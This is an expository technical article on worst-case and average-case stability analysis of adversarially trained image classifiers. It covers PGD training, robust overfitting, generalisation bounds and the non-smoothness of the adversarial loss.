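# Worst-case stability analysis of adversarially trained models under small changes to the training set

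## Adversarial training and the question of one changed training example

Stability analysis is a part of learning theory that studies how much a trained model changes when its training data change slightly. Usually, a researcher trains a model, replaces one training example, trains again in the same way and compares the two models. Worst-case analysis looks for the largest difference over all training sets and replacements. This difference also limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data.

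Adversarial training makes models, mostly image classifiers, resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. But this resistance carries over poorly from the training images to new ones, and since 2021 several groups have used stability analysis to try to explain why.

### Training against an attack

An image classifier with parameters θ takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and outputs a class. The loss g(θ; x, y) measures how badly it does on x when the right class is y, and ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over the n training examples.

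Small changes to the input can easily fool networks trained in this way. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If an attacker can shift every pixel value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network classifies 0.0% correctly. The limit on the shift is called the perturbation radius, ε. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in an image can move by about 3% of its range, which people hardly notice.

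Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence the form that most later work uses. They replaced the ordinary loss with the adversarial loss, the largest loss the model suffers on any input within distance ε of the example:

h(θ; x, y) = max g(θ; x′, y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The goal of adversarial training is to find the θ that minimizes the average of h over the training set. Each update therefore involves searching for a harmful perturbation and then changing the model.

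For a large network nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so the search relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point x₀ within the allowed range around x and repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + s · sign ∇ₓ g(θ; xₖ, y) )

The gradient ∇ₓg shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the full attack step s, commonly 2/255. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, a pixel value of 100/255 may be allowed to move between 92/255 and 108/255. If the random start puts it at 105/255 and the gradient there is positive, one step brings it to 107/255. A second step in the same direction would give 109/255, so the projection sets it to 108/255. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to cross the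 whole range.

The update of the model is an ordinary gradient step, except that it uses the perturbed image x′ in place of the original:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇_θ g(θₜ; x′, y)

where α is the training step size. In practice the step averages this gradient over a batch of images. Then the attack starts afresh against the new parameters. A classical theorem of optimisation, due to Danskin, justifies treating x′ as fixed while differentiating, provided that x′ is a true maximiser and the loss is continuously differentiable. Mądry and colleagues conceded that neither condition holds for their networks, and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily in training all the same.

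PGD can only underestimate the adversarial loss, since a better search might find an image with higher loss. To see how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attack ended at many different points, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare image with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven attack steps at ε = 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

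### Two different small changes

The perturbation in these formulas is a change to an input. At test time, the attacker changes the image by at most ε and leaves θ fixed. Stability analysis concerns a change to the training set, which alters θ but not the test images. The radius ε does not limit this change, so a photograph of a frog may replace a photograph of a truck. The change is small only in the sense that the other n − 1 examples stay the same, which is 49,999 out of 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Two training sets of the same size that differ in one example are called neighbouring datasets.

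A model can be robust to changes in its inputs but very sensitive to changes in its training set, or the reverse. For example, a learning rule might give every image the label of the first training example. Perturbing an image cannot alter the output, because the output does not depend on the image. But replacing the first training example can change every prediction. Conversely, a rule that ignores its training data and always returns the same fragile network is perfectly stable under changes to the training set but not robust to input perturbations.

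In adversarial training the two changes are connected, because ε limits how far the attack can push each image before the model learns from it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) built their analysis on this connection in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, but there ε is a setting of the training procedure, not a measure of the distance between neighbouring datasets.

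### The robust generalisation gap and robust overfitting

A low adversarial loss on the training images is of little use if it does not extend to new ones. The robust generalisation gap is the expected adversarial loss on new data minus the adversarial loss on the training set:

gap = E[h(θ; x, y)] − (1/n) Σᵢ h(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The expectation is over fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Experimenters estimate it with a test set and usually report accuracy under attack instead of loss. The gap is different from the drop between a model's clean and robust accuracy on the test set, which compares two kinds of input and doesn't measure performance on the training data.

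In ordinary deep learning, long training seldom hurts test performance, which keeps improving or levels off even as networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using a PGD attack with ten steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255. On the two CIFAR datasets, the training step size started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they started from another group's adversarially trained networks and continued the training at ε = 4/255.

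On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut in step size. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. This pattern is called robust overfitting. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the final robust figure averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best robust epoch | Clean accuracy, end |
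|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 8.2 points while clean accuracy rose slightly, so someone tracking only clean test accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet result is the largest and the noisiest. Robust accuracy varied by almost nine points over the last epochs, and clean accuracy fell sharply along with it.

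Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, which could make the early networks look better than they are in the "best" figures. To check this, they set aside 1,000 training images for a smaller network and stopped where accuracy on those was highest. The robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the epoch chosen using the test set, so the choice of epoch accounts for almost none of the effect.

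Most attempts to prevent the decline also failed. Smoother step-size schedules gave smoother accuracy curves, but with a lower peak and the same downturn. Wider networks reached a higher peak but still lost accuracy afterwards. Standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large parameters and two methods of randomly altering the training images, did no better than stopping training early. Only extra images improved on early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier reduced robust error to 40.2%.

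These findings changed how people read earlier results, because much of the apparent progress had come from when training stopped. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust performance, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture under the same attack.

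In robust overfitting, a network withstands a strong attack on its training images but not on new ones. This is a failure to generalise, so stability analysis may apply to it. Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem that arises in training with a fast one-step attack. The network learns to withstand only that weak attack and fails against a stronger one even on the training images.

### Where robust accuracy stands now

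The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, from a network by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network has 93.68% accuracy on clean images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. On the same leaderboard, the original network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the entry from Rice and colleagues has 53.42%. The mean robust accuracy of the 98 robust models that Bunzel (2026) took from the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* is 53.44%.

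All these figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is stronger than the PGD runs above, or from an even stronger attack where one exists. A modified version of the leading network has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack alone, but only 73.10% under an attack designed for the modification. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found.

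Additional training data explains a good part of the rise. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. The leaderboard's best entries with neither extra nor synthetic images reach only about 58%. Small networks do worse still. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18, a common small architecture, reached 50.45% with a fast form of adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as scale increases. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the perturbations had made the original label wrong.

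The leaderboard lists no training accuracies, so it cannot show whether the robust generalisation gap has closed. Training curves show that it has not closed for a fixed training set. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined. The decline was severe at ε = 8/255 and much milder at 2/255, and any explanation has to account for this dependence on the radius. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, observed the same rise and fall in standard PGD training, while robust accuracy on the training set kept climbing. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, consider synthetic images arguably the most effective remedy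 so far. Adding synthetic images increases the number of training examples, n, but does not explain why adversarial training generalises so poorly from the n examples it has.

### From one example to new data

A thought experiment connects the gap with neighbouring datasets. Suppose one network is trained on a set that contains a certain photograph, and a second is trained on the same set with a fresh photograph in its place. We then measure both networks' adversarial loss on the original photograph, which only the first network has seen in training. The second network's loss minus the first's is one sample of the difference between loss on new data and loss on training data, and its average over random draws of the data is exactly the expected robust generalisation gap.

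If replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any example by at most some amount, the expected generalisation gap cannot exceed that amount. Xiao and colleagues take this result from the theory of ordinary training, where it helps explain why networks generalise well. It gives a less reassuring answer for adversarial training, and finding that answer requires working out how far the trained model can move when one training example changes and what that distance implies for its performance on new data.

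## Choosing a measure of sensitivity: worst case or average

To measure how much a trained model depends on one training example, a researcher has to decide how to treat four things: the initial training set, the example to change, the input used to compare the original and retrained models, and the randomness of training. For each, the researcher can take the worst case or an average. The choice matters because, for the same algorithm, one measure can equal 1 and another 0.01.

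### Four definitions

Let z = (x, y) be an image with its label, S = (z₁, …, zₙ) a training set, S′ a neighbouring dataset, and A(S) the parameters that the training algorithm A returns when trained on S. Adversarial training uses the adversarial loss h, but the definitions apply to any loss.

An algorithm has uniform stability γ if

E_A[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z) ] ≤ γ, for all neighbouring S and S′ and all z

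The expectation E_A averages over the randomness of training, such as the initial parameters, the order of the images and the random starting points of PGD. The formula takes the worst case over everything else and involves no data distribution. The training set may consist of mislabelled noise, the replacement may be the most disruptive image possible, and the test point z may be any image, including the replacement itself.

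Uniform argument stability measures the same worst case for the parameters instead of the loss. It is the largest value of E_A‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ over all neighbouring datasets, and it involves no test point. *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) uses this measure. It converts easily into uniform stability. If the norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters never exceeds L, then moving the parameters by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld, and Xiao and colleagues point out that the adversarial loss has the same L as the ordinary loss it is built from. The conversion does not work in reverse, because swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, can move the parameters a long way without changing any output.

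Hypothesis stability replaces most of the maxima with averages. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define it for algorithms without randomness as a bound on

E[ |h(A(S); z) − h(A(S without zᵢ); z)| ]

where the training set and the test point z are independent draws from the data distribution. Only the position i is a worst case. The change is a removal, not a replacement, but this makes little difference: a replacement has at most the effect of two removals.

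On-average stability goes back to replacement. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound

E[ h(A(S); z′) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) ]

with S and z′ drawn from the data distribution and the position i again a worst case. The test point is the replacement example itself, so the formula compares a model that has never seen z′ with one that trained on it. There is no absolute value, so increases and decreases in loss can cancel. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, use the same definition with the adversarial loss.

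| Measure | Change | Dataset | Changed example | Test point | Training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | replacement | worst | worst | worst | average |
| Uniform argument stability | replacement | worst | worst | none (parameter distance) | average |
| Hypothesis stability | removal | average | average, worst position | average, independent of the dataset | none |
| On-average stability | replacement | average | average, worst position | the replacement example | average |

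### From nearest neighbours to gradient descent

The idea began with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Its training error is zero however badly it does on new data, because every training example is its own closest neighbour. Rogers and Wagner therefore studied a different estimate, now called the leave-one-out error, in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (1978). Computing this error means removing each training example in turn, classifying it using the others and counting the mistakes.

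For any rule that looks only at the k closest examples, Rogers and Wagner showed that the mean-square difference between this estimate and the true error rate is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the data distribution. *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) gives the bound as (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². With one neighbour and 50,000 examples, the root-mean-square difference is therefore at most about 1.1 percentage points. The bound holds because removing a training example can change the label of a new point only if the example was among the point's k closest, which happens with probability k/n.

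The main alternative to stability in learning theory, uniform convergence, requires training error and true error to be close for every function the algorithm could return. It fails for nearest-neighbour rules because they can return functions of unlimited complexity. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) stress in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that stability is a property of the learning rule and not of the set of functions from which it chooses. They also construct problems that an algorithm can learn even though uniform convergence fails. This makes stability attractive for large neural networks, which, like nearest-neighbour rules, can fit their training data perfectly.

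Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability and showed that many standard methods have it. If an algorithm minimises a convex loss plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of the solution, its uniform stability is typically at most a constant divided by λn. But requiring stability in the worst case excludes some good methods. Nearest-neighbour rules have no useful uniform stability, even though their hypothesis stability is excellent, because a test point right beside the changed example can always get a different label.

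Counting mistakes causes a similar problem. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and training involves no randomness, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 if replacing one training example never changes whether a prediction is right, and 1 otherwise. Robust accuracy also counts mistakes, so stability results for adversarial training concern the adversarial loss instead. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided the problem by using a continuous loss that is never smaller than the error count. The usual cross-entropy loss also works after rescaling. It is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) on any misclassified image, so the robust error rate is at most the average adversarial loss divided by ln 2.

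These early results mostly applied to algorithms that find the exact minimum of their objective, which neural network training does not do. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) analyzed stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, one update at a time. They changed the definition of stability to average over the randomness in training, and showed that the method is uniformly stable if it takes few enough steps of small enough size, even when the loss is not convex. Xiao and colleagues adopted this definition for adversarial training.

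### The swapping proof

The main step of a short proof compares two networks on the same photograph, one trained with that photograph and one trained without it. The proof starts with n training examples and one extra example z′, all drawn independently from the same distribution.

1. The expected training loss is the average over i of E[h(A(S); zᵢ)]. Each term is the loss on an example that the model has trained on.
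2. Now swap zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them changes no expectation. The swap turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾, and therefore E[h(A(S); zᵢ)] = E[h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)].
3. The example z′ is not in S, so the expected loss on new data is E[h(A(S); z′)].
4. Subtracting the training loss from the loss on new data gives

E[gap] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ h(A(S); z′) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) ]

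Each term on the right compares, on the same example, two models whose training sets differ in one place. If the algorithm has uniform stability γ, each term is at most γ, and so is their average. The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most γ. Exchanging the roles of the two datasets shows that it is also at least −γ.

The proof uses the worst case only in that last remark. Every step up to the displayed equation is exact, and on-average stability bounds the terms on the right. On-average stability is therefore enough to bound the expected gap, as Kuzborskij and Lampert state in a theorem. If the algorithm treats all positions in the training set alike, the n terms are equal, and the smallest valid on-average constant is the expected gap itself. Getting a numerical bound therefore still requires bounding the difference between the two models from what is known about the training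 procedure.

The proof doesn't use smoothness or convexity, and h could even be the loss that an imperfect PGD attack finds, as long as the same attack is used on training and test images. The proof does require training and test examples to come from the same distribution. For a network trained on synthetic images, such as the leading one on CIFAR-10, stability therefore limits only the gap between the loss on those images and the loss on new images from the same generators. It doesn't limit any further gap caused by differences between synthetic images and real photographs.

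### One-of-a-kind examples

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that 1% of the images in some data source resemble no others. A model can learn the label of such an image only by training on it, which cuts the loss on it from 1 to 0. The other 99% each resemble many others, and the loss on them doesn't depend on whether any particular image is in the training set.

On-average stability is the expected difference in loss on a random replacement example z′ between the model trained without it and the model trained with it. With probability 0.01, z′ is one of a kind and the losses are 1 and 0 respectively. Otherwise the two losses are equal. The average difference is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. This is also the true generalisation gap, because the model makes no errors on the one-of-a-kind images in its training set and fails on all the new ones.

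Uniform stability measures how much the loss changes for the worst replacement and the worst test point. If we put a one-of-a-kind image into the training set and test on that image, the loss changes by 1. The resulting bound on the gap is also 1, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1 for any loss between 0 and 1. If only one image in a million is one of a kind, the on-average stability and the gap both fall to 0.000001, but the uniform stability is still 1.

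Hypothesis stability, by contrast, understates the gap. It is evaluated on an independent image, which is never the one-of-a-kind image removed from the training set, so it equals 0 even though the gap is 0.01. For this reason, Bousquet and Elisseeff use hypothesis stability to control only the leave-one-out error. For the training error, they use a variant that measures the loss on the removed example, and this variant equals 0.01 here.

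The worst-case value reflects how the same algorithm can behave on other data sources. When every image in the source is unique, it memorises its training set perfectly and fails on everything new, so the gap between its training and test error is 1. Any single bound that holds for this algorithm on every possible data source must therefore be at least 1.

### What the worst case adds

A bound on uniform stability holds for every data distribution, because the definition of uniform stability doesn't refer to one. Researchers can often derive such a bound before seeing any data, from a few constants such as L, the step size α and the number of steps T. On-average bounds require more knowledge of the data. Those of Kuzborskij and Lampert, for example, depend on the expected loss at the starting parameters and on how much gradients vary between examples. But a uniform bound is the same for an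 easy dataset and a hard one, so it cannot explain why the same algorithm generalises well on SVHN and badly on CIFAR-100.

Worst-case stability can also bound the gap for a single training set with high probability. The swapping proof bounds only the average gap over all possible training sets, whereas a practitioner has just one. If the gap were +0.3 for half of all training sets and −0.3 for the other half, its expectation would be zero, but every individual estimate would be off by 0.3. Training many models and keeping the one with the lowest training loss makes the problem worse, because it favours runs in which training loss is misleadingly low. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, give this as a reason to want bounds that fail only with some small probability δ, and note that on-average stability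 does not imply such bounds.

Guarantees of this kind can be weak when they are based on an average measure. In the one-of-a-kind example with n = 50,000, the gap has an expected value of 0.01, but the bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff derive from the loss on the removed example limits it only to 0.77 with 90% confidence.

Uniform stability gives a much better bound on the gap between the loss on new data and the average training loss. Let n be the number of training examples and M the largest possible loss. Replacing one training example changes the loss on new data by at most γ. It changes the average training loss by at most γ + M/n, where M/n accounts for the replaced example's own share of the average. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + M/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, a quantity that depends on n independent inputs, each of which can change it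 by at most c, seldom differs from its mean by much more than c√n. For the gap, this gives a deviation of order γ√n + M/√n. The inequality requires a worst-case measure of stability because the limit c must hold for every training set.

The factor √n is a serious weakness because, in several convex problems, the algorithms with the best test loss have γ of about 1/√n, so γ√n stays at about 1 however much data there is. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) replaced γ√n with √(γM). A year later, Feldman and Vondrak obtained a term proportional to γ, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof bounds the gap on the full dataset using smaller datasets, and repeating this reduction about log n times leaves a factor of log n in the bound. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) gave a shorter proof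 and a smaller bound. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the last factor of log n.

The table compares the stability terms for n = 50,000, M = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 1/√n ≈ 0.0045, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Source | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√n · √log(1/δ) | 2.1 |
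| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γM) · √log(1/δ) | 0.14 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ · log n · log(n/δ) | 0.75 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ · log n · log(1/δ) | 0.22 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ · log(1/δ) | 0.021 |

Each bound also contains a sampling term M√(log(1/δ)/n), about 0.01 here, which remains even if the algorithm's output does not depend on the training data. The two bounds from 2019 shrink faster than the 2018 bound as n grows, but at the size of CIFAR-10 their logarithms still make them larger.

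The constants matter too. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove a bound with explicit constants. For every p ≥ 2, the p-th moment norm of the gap (the p-th root of the average of |gap|ᵖ) is at most 33pγ + M√(2p/n). Setting p = log(1/δ) and applying Markov's inequality gives an upper bound on the gap of about 1.9 in the example above, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 with 99% confidence would require a γ of about 0.00015, thirty times smaller than in the example. The improved bounds show how the gap scales with n and γ, but they rarely give a useful numerical guarantee for a dataset of this size.

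If we assume only uniform stability and a bounded loss, a better proof can reduce the constants in the upper bound but cannot improve its rate. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that the gap can be of order γ + M/√n. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extended this to small failure probabilities by constructing a stable algorithm whose gap reaches the new upper bound, up to constants, at every confidence level in the usual range. The algorithm is artificial, and the number of features in its inputs typically grows exponentially with n, so it does not show that real training produces gaps this large. Proving a sharper rate would require further information, such as the curvature of the loss or the distribution of the data.

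Xing and colleagues apply Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound to adversarial training. They require the distance between the two trained parameter vectors to be small with high probability over the randomness of training, and the probability that it isn't adds to δ. Xiao and colleagues bound only the expected gap. The swapping proof would also have worked with an average measure, but the worst case let them work from L, T, α and ε without assuming anything about the images.

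### What a test set measures instead

Unlike a stability analysis, held-out test accuracy evaluates one trained model on examples not used in training. For that purpose, it is far more precise than any stability bound. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a network with a true robust accuracy of 50% against some fixed attack will score within about one percentage point of 50% in 95% of cases. Bousquet and colleagues grant that a test set gives a very good estimate, but they study stability to understand how learning algorithms behave when no additional data are available.

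A test score does not show how retraining on altered data would change a network. Two training procedures may both produce networks with 50% robust accuracy, before and after one training image changes. The first may return almost the same network after the change, while the second may return one that fails on quite different test images. Telling the procedures apart requires retraining and comparing the losses image by image.

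### Stable but useless algorithms

Stability does not guarantee accuracy either. A program that answers "frog" to every image, whatever its training data, scores exactly 0 on all four measures, and no attack can change its answers. But only one CIFAR-10 image in ten is a frog, so the program's accuracy is 10%. This accuracy is the same on training and test images, with or without an attack, so the generalisation gap is zero.

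The expected loss on new data is the expected training loss plus the expected gap, and stability limits only the gap. Reducing one often increases the other. Feldman and Vondrák describe a convex problem in which the solution lies within a ball of radius 1 and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² gives uniform stability γ = 4/(λn), so a stronger penalty makes the algorithm more stable, but it can also raise the training loss by up to λ/2. The sum of γ and λ/2 is smallest when λ is of order 1/√n. Then γ is also of order 1/√n, a range in which the bound from 2002 fails.

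Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that a uniformly stable algorithm has to make a significant number of training errors. In gradient descent, the number and size of the steps have the same role as the penalty. A network adversarially trained for a single small step is almost as stable as the frog program and hardly more useful. A lower stability bound is therefore an improvement only if the adversarial loss on the training set also stays low.

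## Working out how smooth the adversarial loss is

The distance between two models trained on neighbouring datasets depends on how each gradient descent step changes it. On average, only one step in n uses the replaced example. In every other step, both runs use the same example, and the distance changes only because the two models have different gradients on it.

A loss is smooth if its gradients at two parameter vectors differ by at most a constant β times the distance between them. Two nearby models then receive almost the same update, and a gradient step of size α on a shared example multiplies their distance by at most 1 + αβ. If the loss is also convex, meaning that it never curves downward, and α is at most 1/β, a step on a shared example can't move the models farther apart.

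These guarantees fail at a kink, a point where the slope jumps. For example, the function |θ| has slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Suppose two models have parameters θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001, and each takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on the same example. Their parameters become −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

### How the maximum creates kinks

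The adversarial loss can have kinks even if the ordinary loss has none. Suppose an attacker can choose between two inputs, one with loss θ and the other with loss −θ. Both losses are straight lines, but their maximum is |θ|, which has a kink at 0. In general, each allowed input x′ gives a smooth curve in θ, and the adversarial loss at each θ is the value of the highest curve. A kink appears where the highest curve changes to one with a different slope. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) describes these points as the parameters at which an arbitrarily small change makes the worst-case input jump.

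The simplest full example is logistic regression with a single input number x, a label y of 1 or −1 and a single parameter θ. The ordinary loss is ℓ(yθx), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Since ℓ falls as its argument rises, the attacker makes yθx′ as small as possible. Moving x by at most ε can lower it by ε|θ|, so the adversarial loss is

h(θ; x, y) = ℓ(yθx − ε|θ|)

The slope of ℓ at zero is −1/2, so the slope of h approaches (ε − yx)/2 as θ approaches zero from the right and −(ε + yx)/2 as θ approaches zero from the left. These slopes differ by ε. The worst-case input is x − yε when θ is positive and x + yε when θ is negative, so it jumps from one end of the allowed range to the other as θ changes sign.

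Liu and colleagues plot this loss for x = 1 and y = −1. At ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0. At ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss falls as θ approaches zero from either side, and the kink is its minimum. A model with θ = 0 ignores its input, and no model can do better on this example because an attacker who can move x by more than its own size can reverse its sign. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, if ε is large enough, the adversarial loss is lowest for a model that gives every input the same output.

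### Why L∞ attacks create more kinks

When the input has more than one coordinate, where the kinks are depends on how the attack measures distance. An L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while the L∞ attack used in most image experiments limits the change to each pixel value separately.

In linear regression, the model predicts xᵀθ and the ordinary loss is (xᵀθ − y)². The attacker tries to push the prediction further from y. An L2 attack can shift it by up to ε‖θ‖₂, where ‖θ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of θ, which gives the loss (|xᵀθ − y| + ε‖θ‖₂)². An L∞ attack can shift the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Multiplying out the square then gives the formula of Xing and colleagues:

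h(θ; x, y) = (xᵀθ − y)² + ε²‖θ‖₁² + 2ε‖θ‖₁|xᵀθ − y|

Both losses have a kink where the model fits the example exactly, because the attacker can then do equal damage by pushing the prediction up or down. The other kinks come from the norms. The norm ‖θ‖₂ has a kink only at θ = 0, but ‖θ‖₁ has one wherever a coordinate of θ is zero. For a linear model on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 attack adds a kink at one point and the L∞ attack adds kinks along 3,072 hyperplanes.

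The difference comes from the geometry of the attacks. The worst L2 perturbation points along θ or directly against it, so it turns gradually as θ turns. The worst L∞ perturbation is always at a corner of a cube, and it jumps to another corner when a coordinate of θ changes sign. For example, if θ changes from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) while the prediction error keeps its sign, the worst L2 perturbation moves by about 0.02ε, while the worst L∞ perturbation moves by 2ε.

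In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021), Kanai, Yamada and colleagues found the same contrast for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. Under an L2 attack, the adversarial loss is smooth on any set of parameters that keeps a minimum distance from zero. Under an L∞ attack, it is as smooth as the ordinary loss as long as no parameter changes sign, because the worst perturbation then stays at the same corner of the L∞ ball. It has kinks where a parameter changes sign.

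| Linear model | Attack | Where the adversarial loss has kinks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic classification | L2 | θ = 0 |
| Logistic classification | L∞ | any coordinate of θ is zero |
| Regression | L2 | θ = 0, or the model fits the example exactly |
| Regression | L∞ | any coordinate of θ is zero, or the model fits the example exactly |

A randomly chosen θ almost never lies exactly on a kink, but minimising the loss can lead to one. The ‖θ‖₁ terms act like the lasso penalty, which can set coefficients to exactly zero, and penalising the absolute error |xᵀθ − y| favours models that fit some examples exactly. Xing and colleagues point to a related problem in models that overfit. When the training loss is almost zero, its gradient in the input is almost zero too, so the attack has no clear direction and its numerical estimate becomes unstable.

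### The approximate smoothness lemma

Deep networks have no such formulas for the worst-case input. But the attack can move that input only so far, and this limits how much the gradient can jump. The lemma needs two assumptions about the ordinary loss g:

‖∇_θ g(θ₁; x, y) − ∇_θ g(θ₂; x, y)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇_θ g(θ; x₁, y) − ∇_θ g(θ; x₂, y)‖ ≤ L_z‖x₁ − x₂‖

The first is ordinary smoothness. The second limits how much the parameter gradient changes when the input changes, with the input distance measured in the same norm as the attack. The adversarial loss h then satisfies

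‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_zε

Liu and colleagues proved this bound, and Xiao and colleagues based their stability analysis on it. Xiao and colleagues call a loss η-approximately smooth if its gradients at any two parameter settings differ by at most β times the distance between the settings, plus a fixed amount η. For the adversarial loss, η = 2L_zε.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let x₁ be a worst-case input for θ₁ and x₂ one for θ₂. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of h at θ₁ is the gradient of g at θ₁ with the input fixed at x₁, and likewise for θ₂ and x₂.
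2. Change the parameters from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the input at x₁. By the first assumption, the gradient changes by at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.
3. Now change the input from x₁ to x₂. Both lie within ε of the original example, so they are at most 2ε apart, and by the second assumption the gradient changes by at most 2L_zε. Adding the two changes gives the bound.

At a kink there can be several worst-case inputs with different gradients, and an optimiser may use any weighted average of these gradients, called a subgradient. The bound still holds between two such averages because it applies to every pair of gradients, one from each average.

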